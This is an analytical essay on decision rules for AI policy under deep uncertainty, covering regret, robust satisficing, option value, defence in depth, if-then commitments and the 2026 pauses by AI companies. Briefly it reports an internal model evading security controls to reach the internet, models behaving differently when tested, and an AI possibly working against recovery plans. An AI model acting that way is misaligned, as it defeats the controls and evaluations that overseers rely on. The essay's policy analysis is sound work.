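The regret rule has an odd weakness. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, an emergency programme in which governments seize the world's most powerful computers and spend most of their budgets on controlling AI. It yields −500 in both the mirage and normal futures and 60 in the autonomous one. Its maximum regret is 600, so nobody using this rule would choose it. With a 20% chance of the mirage future, the programme wouldn't have the highest expected value at any value of *p* either.

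But the best possible result in the autonomous future is now 60 instead of −20, which adds 80 to every other policy's regret in that future. The safeguards' maximum regret rises from 80 to 160, while the halt's maximum regret stays at 100 because it occurs in the normal future. A planner who preferred the safeguards now has to switch to the halt, although neither policy has changed. Anyone who can add options to the list can therefore influence the choice.

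Planners could try to remove silly options before calculating regret, for example by discarding any policy that does worse than some other policy in every future. The emergency programme passes that test because it does best in the autonomous future. To remove it, the planners would have to judge that such a future is too unlikely to justify the programme's cost, which again relies on probability.

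Lempert and colleagues favour regret because leaders want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives. On that view, the switch makes some sense, since the emergency programme gives critics one more thing that leaders could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad think the effect of unwanted options is a more serious problem. They add that regret is a poor guide to catastrophe, because a disaster is still bad when nobody could have prevented it.

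Another approach is to count how often each policy comes out best, but this has a similar flaw. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to an election in which each plausible set of probabilities casts one vote. If a mixture of taxes and subsidies gets 60% of the votes and a tax alone gets 40%, the mixture wins. If the mixture is then offered in two versions and its votes split equally, each version gets 30% and the tax wins. A policy can almost always be divided into versions, so the result may depend on how finely it is divided.

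One proposal is to set a fixed standard for an acceptable result and choose the policy that meets it under the widest range of circumstances. This resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so adding a candidate doesn't take votes away from the others. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend a similar rule called robust satisficing, which means deciding what counts as good enough and then looking for the option that achieves it in the most circumstances.

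Suppose any result under −150 in the table is unacceptable. The safeguards and the halt both pass in all three futures, so planners could choose between them on other grounds, such as the safeguards' much better result in the normal future. If the limit is −50, only the halt passes in all three. The emergency programme changes neither conclusion. The hard question is where to set the limit, but this is a question about values that legislators and the public can debate without being experts on AI.

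### Does robustness hide the probabilities?

Many philosophers and economists would reject these alternatives to expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad cite John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix exact probabilities. He advises using expected value anyway and says to "do your best with probabilities and values". On this view, the alternatives also depend on probabilities but leave them implicit.

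The choice of futures is the clearest example. If planners leave the autonomous future out of the table because it sounds far-fetched, they in effect give it a probability of zero, and full speed then has the smallest maximum regret, at 5 points. If they include every disaster someone can imagine, a planner who looks only at worst results may never approve anything. Somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and that seems to mean judging that their probability isn't too low.

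Counting the cases in which a policy does well adds another hidden assumption, that all the cases are equally likely. Suppose planners keep the probability of the mirage at 20% and consider every value of *p* from 0 to 80%. The halt is best across 52% of that range and the safeguards across 42%. If the planners consider only values up to 50%, the safeguards are best across 67% of the range, although the payoffs are the same.

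Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the evidence supports a range of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. Counting the probabilities that favour a policy would then be like counting votes on a committee, which doesn't imply that one of the members must be right. They admit that this reply doesn't work when planners count futures directly, as they usually do in robust decision making, because exactly one future will happen. They find the objection harder to answer in that case.

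But maximizing expected value can also go badly wrong when the probabilities are guesses. Suppose a planner's best guess for *p* is 4%, which makes full speed about 4 points better than the safeguards. If *p* is actually 30%, full speed is 79 points worse. The main worry behind robust planning is that a policy chosen to fit a guess can lose far more if the guess is wrong than it gains if the guess is right.

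Expected-value theorists can handle this example because, as the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out, someone who is unsure which probability is right can average them. If 4% and 30% seem equally likely to be correct, the planner should act as though *p* were 17%, and the safeguards are clearly the better choice. The two schools therefore often recommend the same policy. They disagree when people can't say how much weight each figure deserves, or when people who must decide together would never accept the same weights. A government in that position can still publish the limits of 5% and 39% and ask which side of them the evidence supports. Lempert and colleagues' method is most useful for showing what a choice depends on, as it does here, and less convincing as a way to avoid judging probabilities altogether.

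### Steps that nobody can take back

Uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution when a decision is irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. They showed that keeping the valley has an extra value, which economists call option value, if people may learn more about what the valley is worth. This is because they can still build the dam later but can't restore the valley once it is flooded.

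A company that lets the public download an AI model faces a similar choice, since it can't recall the copies. Suppose publication is worth 100 if the model is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, and there is a 15% chance that it is dangerous. (These figures are invented.) Publishing now has an expected value of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400, or 25, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose the company could test the model for a year first, which would reduce the benefit of a safe model to 90. If the tests catch a share *d* of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, then

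value of waiting = 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 × (1 − *d*)

Waiting is worth 76.5 if the tests catch every dangerous model, about three times as much as publishing now. It is worth 46.5 if they catch half, and 16.5 if they catch none, in which case the company has lost a year's benefits for nothing. Waiting is the better choice as long as the tests catch more than about one dangerous model in seven.

Option value is a reason to wait only if people will learn something in time. It is also consistent with maximizing expected value. The mistake in publishing at once is to compare "publish" only with "never publish", when "publish later" is also an option.

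Waiting can also close off options. A government that delays building vaccine factories won't have them if a pandemic starts next year. If one AI company delays publishing a model, a rival may publish a similar one, and the first company's choice will then matter little. A halt to AI development could also be hard to reverse if it created a powerful enforcement agency with an interest in its own survival. Planners need to ask which choices each option, including doing nothing, would close off.

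Willis and colleagues apply this thinking to AI when they recommend keeping the ability to modify AI systems or return to earlier versions if something goes wrong. A hospital can do this easily while it still has its old software and staff who can work without AI. It becomes harder each year the hospital hires and trains people on the assumption that AI will be available.

### Preparing for the forecast to be wrong

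Robust planning still relies on people to imagine the right range of futures. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, doubts that they can do this reliably. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) argues that military planners will always need predictions and want better ones than anyone can make, so they should prepare to be wrong. Danzig supports planning for several scenarios but doesn't expect it to prevent surprises.

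One of his examples is a US military document that describes the world as a British strategist would have seen it. In 1900 the likely enemy was France. By 1910 France was an ally and the enemy was Germany. By 1920 Germany had lost a world war and Britain was in a naval race with its former allies, the United States and Japan. The document concludes that prediction is impossible, but then gives its own view of the future.

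Such mistakes can last as long as the equipment. The United States designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where bombs buried in roads were a major threat and fuel for its thirsty Abrams tanks was hard to deliver. Danzig asks how an engineer should design a tank without knowing where, when or how an army will use it. He has five suggestions:

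- Shorten the time between an idea and its use, and leave some design decisions until late in the process.
- Build factories that can switch quickly to a different product.
- Choose equipment that people can adapt to new tasks.
- Buy more things that are meant to last only a short time.
- Support competing approaches, even if this looks wasteful.

Deciding faster and deciding later both shorten the time between making a choice and putting it to use, which leaves less to predict. A law on AI could apply this by requiring tests for the most capable models now and letting a regulator update the list of tests every few months.

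Danzig also discusses systems that detect biological attacks. These systems tested the air for a short list of known pathogens, while biotechnology was making it easier to create new ones. Metagenomic sequencing fits his advice much better because it doesn't depend on such a list.

His suggestions cost money because a factory that can make many products usually makes each one at a higher cost than a specialised factory would, and short-lived equipment needs replacing sooner. These costs are visible every year, while the benefit appears only after a surprise, so budget officials will be tempted to cut the spending.

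Several AI teams that try different safety methods are less likely to all make the same fatal mistake. But if those teams belong to companies racing to release products, competition may also lead them to skip tests. A government could get much of the benefit of this variety by funding independent safety teams that have nothing to sell.

### From flood walls to AI policy

Planners have used these methods mostly for water, floods, energy and climate. Few studies appear to have applied them fully to AI policy, by simulating many futures and searching for the conditions under which each policy fails. Pilditch applies some of the ideas to the narrower question of how organisations should use language models when they make difficult decisions. He suggests, for example, matching the instructions people give a model, and the way they judge its answers, to the kind of uncertainty in the problem. Willis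 and colleagues advise governments to adapt their plans to uncertainties that research can't remove, but they don't test a particular AI law across many simulated futures.

Planning is difficult partly because good models are lacking. A flood planner can't predict next century's rainfall, but she knows how water flows over a wall of a given height. Nobody knows as reliably how a licensing rule would change the behaviour of AI companies, or how much an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk of losing control. Running a bad model thousands of times can make its results look much better supported than they are.

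Some existing models of AI risk could be a starting point. Gan found, for example, that a regulator couldn't cap both risk and delay if safety research was too unproductive, which is the kind of failure condition analysts look for in robust decision making. They could vary the other assumptions in the same way, add models built by people who disagree with Gan, and see which policies fail in nearly all of them. A government could use the results to decide which facts to measure first, though not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

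## Which preparations hold up across different futures?

A preparation for AI is easiest to defend if it would be worth having whether AI falls short of expectations, spreads slowly through ordinary institutions or becomes powerful in its own right. Few measures fully meet that standard, and even one that does can fail if the people who pay for it get little of the benefit.

### Choosing what comes first

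In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In *Superintelligence* he added that if research never stops, people will probably acquire every important capability eventually. Policy would then influence the order in which technologies arrive more than whether they arrive.

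Suppose a new weapon carries a 10% risk of ending civilisation and superintelligent AI carries a 20% risk, but a superintelligent system that turned out well would remove the danger from the weapon. If the AI comes first, the total risk is 20%. If the weapon comes first, civilisation has to survive both, and the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before certain other dangerous technologies for this reason. But if the extra years before AI arrived let people cut its risk to below about 11%, it would be safer for the weapon to come first.

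Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle into advice for governments and research funders in 2022. They wanted funders to favour technologies that defend against a danger, make a risky technology safer or replace it with something less risky. Wastewater monitoring defends against engineered viruses, for example, and solar power can replace coal. They cited the promotion of low-emission technologies as a precedent, and argued that changing when technologies arrive can still help after a harmful one has begun to spread. Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to come before cognitive enhancement, which applies the same idea to people.

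However, protective and dangerous uses are often hard to separate. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that an AI system could learn what people want from their judgements of its behaviour. Several of them saw this as safety research. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, whose success intensified competition among AI companies.

A project that could help both defenders and attackers can still reduce risk if it brings the defence forward by more than the matching attack, but funders rarely know how much sooner either would arrive. They can be more confident about technologies that are nearly useless to an attacker, such as better masks and indoor air filters, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

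Speeding up a defence mostly costs taxpayers or donors money. Slowing down a dangerous technology also harms people who would have benefited from it, such as patients waiting for a treatment, and, as Yudkowsky noted, it needs much wider cooperation. The part of Bostrom's principle that favours speeding up defences is therefore much easier to justify across all three futures.

### Several chances to stop a disaster

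No defence works every time, so it helps to have several. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Then

risk of extinction = *p* × *r* × *s*

where *p* is the chance that prevention fails, *r* is the chance that the response then fails too, and *s* is the chance that nobody survives after both have failed.

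If each figure is 10%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one figure halves that risk. A refuge that halves *s* therefore reduces the risk of extinction as much as a treaty that halves *p*, although the treaty also saves people who would die in a smaller catastrophe. Money is best spent on the layer where it buys the largest proportional improvement, which may be one that others have neglected.

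Layers help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose each of the three fails 10% of the time for its own reasons, but there is also a 1% chance that a single fault disables them all. The risk of extinction then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If governments used one AI model to screen DNA orders, track outbreaks and plan food deliveries, an error in that model could disable all three layers.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience rather than non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or limits on downloadable models. They say non-proliferation gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, concentrates power, and makes society depend on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, such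 as email filters, which can catch a deceptive message whichever model wrote it.

The case for resilience is strong for dangers that grow slowly or cause repairable damage. It is weaker for a pathogen that spreads worldwide before anyone detects it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that a set of measures, including keeping the most capable models private, would remove most of the pandemic risk that AI adds. Resilience may also fail against an AI system that can anticipate a recovery plan and work against it.

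The Federation of American Scientists recommends parts of both approaches. It wants governments to delay broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, and to strengthen cyber defences and public health plans. It also warns against using resilience as an excuse to ignore risks that could have been prevented earlier.

Resilience and non-proliferation burden different people. Utilities pay for backup equipment but get only part of the benefit, as with cybersecurity, so they will probably buy too little without a subsidy or a legal requirement. Limits on downloadable models hurt the researchers and small firms that use those models, and help the large companies that sell access to private ones.

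### Promises with a trigger

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Under an if-then commitment, a developer that finds a specified dangerous ability in a model must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. Someone who doubts that AI will develop such abilities gives up almost nothing by agreeing, because she doesn't expect the condition to be met.

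Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched each level of capability with the protections it would need. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy changed the company's behaviour at least once, when it led to stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

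In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company kept its existing protections but turned some planned ones, including a demanding standard for preventing the theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

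Anthropic gave up the pledge because of its rivals, not because AI had turned out to be less dangerous. Supporters of if-then commitments had foreseen this problem. An early description of these commitments, quoted in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, warned that such rules might be too hard to enforce on everyone, so that only responsible companies would follow them.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals with deadlines, along with reports on its models' risks every three to six months. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward programme for finding such gaps. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. Goals like this can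 produce useful work, but a company that misses one faces mainly embarrassment, whereas keeping the old promise could have meant giving up a product.

Even a company determined to keep its promise needs a test that shows when a model meets the condition. Suppose a rule applies once AI can complete tasks that take a human 40 hours, but the test can't measure beyond 16. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI will go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, and the test will give the same reading the whole time. METR's measurements have already reached a similar ceiling. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that Anthropic acknowledges growing uncertainty about measuring thresholds, particularly in biology.

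A trigger can also fail before models reach a test's maximum score, because some models behave differently when they detect a test, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. When models do reach the maximum, one remedy is to treat that score as meeting the trigger's condition until someone builds a harder test. This rule would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but it would sometimes restrict a harmless model. For example, AI matched top virologists on a written test before novices who used it showed any clear gain in the laboratory.

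### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down without a formal trigger. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler compared the AI industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver has to slow down behind a safety car. The AI companies, however, had no formal agreement to slow down.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's claim that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

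On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model from November until at least January. He stressed that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety work and protect its models from theft. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Smaller research projects have continued, so the company is still trying to make its models more capable.

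Outsiders can't easily check the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something, even if outsiders have to take its word for the exact dates.

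It is also unclear how much a pause hurts the company that makes it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went to paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and free users, so a slower schedule could save money in the short run. Losing a lead may hurt the company more. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June.

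### How much time would slowing down buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes legislation that would require companies developing the most advanced AI to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

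His last proposal would let a regulator block models that passed a capability threshold without corresponding improvements in safety. He leaves the regulator to set the thresholds. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exception for safety research.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of these delays with a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

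The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these numbers are medians of wide ranges, and they come from a group that expects AI to speed up its own development. But they show how a delay that sounds long can postpone dangerous capabilities very little.

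OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and society could raise the limits as confidence in safety grew. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

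Unlike an exam score, perplexity can still show progress after a model has answered every exam question correctly. But low perplexity doesn't show whether a model can help make a weapon. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, according to the Chinese-language UA.News report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

Some opponents doubt the companies' motives. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also rejects a slowdown, but developers would need fewer of his company's chips if they slowed down. According to UA.News, a joint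 slowdown could count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

Fear of foreign rivals is harder to answer. Donald Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Lifland thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

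The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry encourages everyone to race, and that its safety standards remain far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, but believes a leading company can move others towards better practices. Who is right depends largely on how long safety research will take and whether China would keep an agreement, and neither side has good evidence on either question.

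### Choices that may close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't always leave the hardest problems to later, more capable AI, because some of these problems will arrive before such AI does, and some of the best solutions will no longer be available by the time it does.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 are squeezed into ten years. In that version of history, the United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If technology sped up tenfold, people would still think at their usual speed and many institutions would keep their usual schedules, so leaders would make such decisions with far less thought.

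Agreements to share power may also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will hold it. The Outer Space Treaty is a partial precedent. Governments agreed in 1967, two years before anyone landed on the Moon, that no country could claim it. But early agreements can miss questions that become important later, and this one left it unclear whether companies could own what they mined in space.

Leaving a problem to superintelligent AI works only if the choice is still open when that AI arrives, the AI is trustworthy, and the people who control it let others benefit. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, waiting has only about a 50% chance of working. Acting early can also go wrong, because a bad rule may be hard to remove. Temporary rules with a fixed review date would reduce that danger.

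MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions for today depend on their forecast to different degrees. Better tools for collective decisions would be useful even if AI changed society slowly. Laws on the rights of digital beings would matter mainly if AI became something much stranger than software. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, to protect against extreme concentrations of power. Such broad access conflicts with limits meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

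### Which measures depend on one forecast?

The table gives a judgement of how each kind of preparation would fare. It lists short waiting periods separately from a long international pause because their drawbacks differ so much.

| Preparation | If AI disappoints | If AI spreads slowly | If AI becomes autonomous | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster work on defences that attackers can't use | Still useful against natural pandemics | Useful | Useful against some attacks | Taxpayers and donors |
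| Resilience | Useful in any disaster | Very useful | May fail against a capable opponent | Utilities, their customers and taxpayers |
| If-then commitments | Almost free | Useful if tests keep up | Valuable if all leading developers comply | Developers that comply when rivals don't |
| Waiting periods of weeks or months | Little lost | Some benefits arrive later | A little more time to prepare | Leading developers |
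| Long international pause | Mostly wasted diplomacy | Years of lost benefits | Possibly decisive | People who would have benefited from AI |
| Early agreements on power and rights | Mostly unused | Some use | Possibly decisive | Those who would otherwise have gained most |

Spending on resilience and purely defensive technology is easiest for all three camps to accept. People who think AI is a mirage can support hospital capacity and backup power for reasons unrelated to AI. They should also accept an if-then commitment, provided a test they trust determines whether the condition has been met. A long pause makes sense only to someone who thinks that dangerous autonomy is fairly likely and that the extra years would greatly reduce the danger.

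The Federation of American Scientists looked in 2026 for policies that would work across several futures, and its list overlaps heavily with the top half of the table. It recommends better testing and early warning, tighter security for the most capable models, human control over high-risk uses, stronger defences and more resilience. It also recommends delaying access to some dangerous capabilities, a much narrower measure than slowing AI development as a whole.

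The federation treats government expertise as the basis for all of these measures. Officials who can test AI for themselves would waste less money on products that don't work. They would also be better able to catch unreliable systems before hospitals or armies depend on them, and to recognise a dangerous model without relying on its developer's word. The main cost is salaries high enough to compete with AI companies, a small loss compared with delaying a useful technology for years.

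The federation also suggests asking whether evidence about a risk is likely to arrive in time to change course. People who doubt it will could compromise by preparing for a pause without starting one. Governments could place evaluators inside AI companies, develop ways to verify an agreement with China, and pass laws that let them stop a training run. Someone who opposes a pause today could support all three, because a government that changed its mind later might not have time to put them in place.
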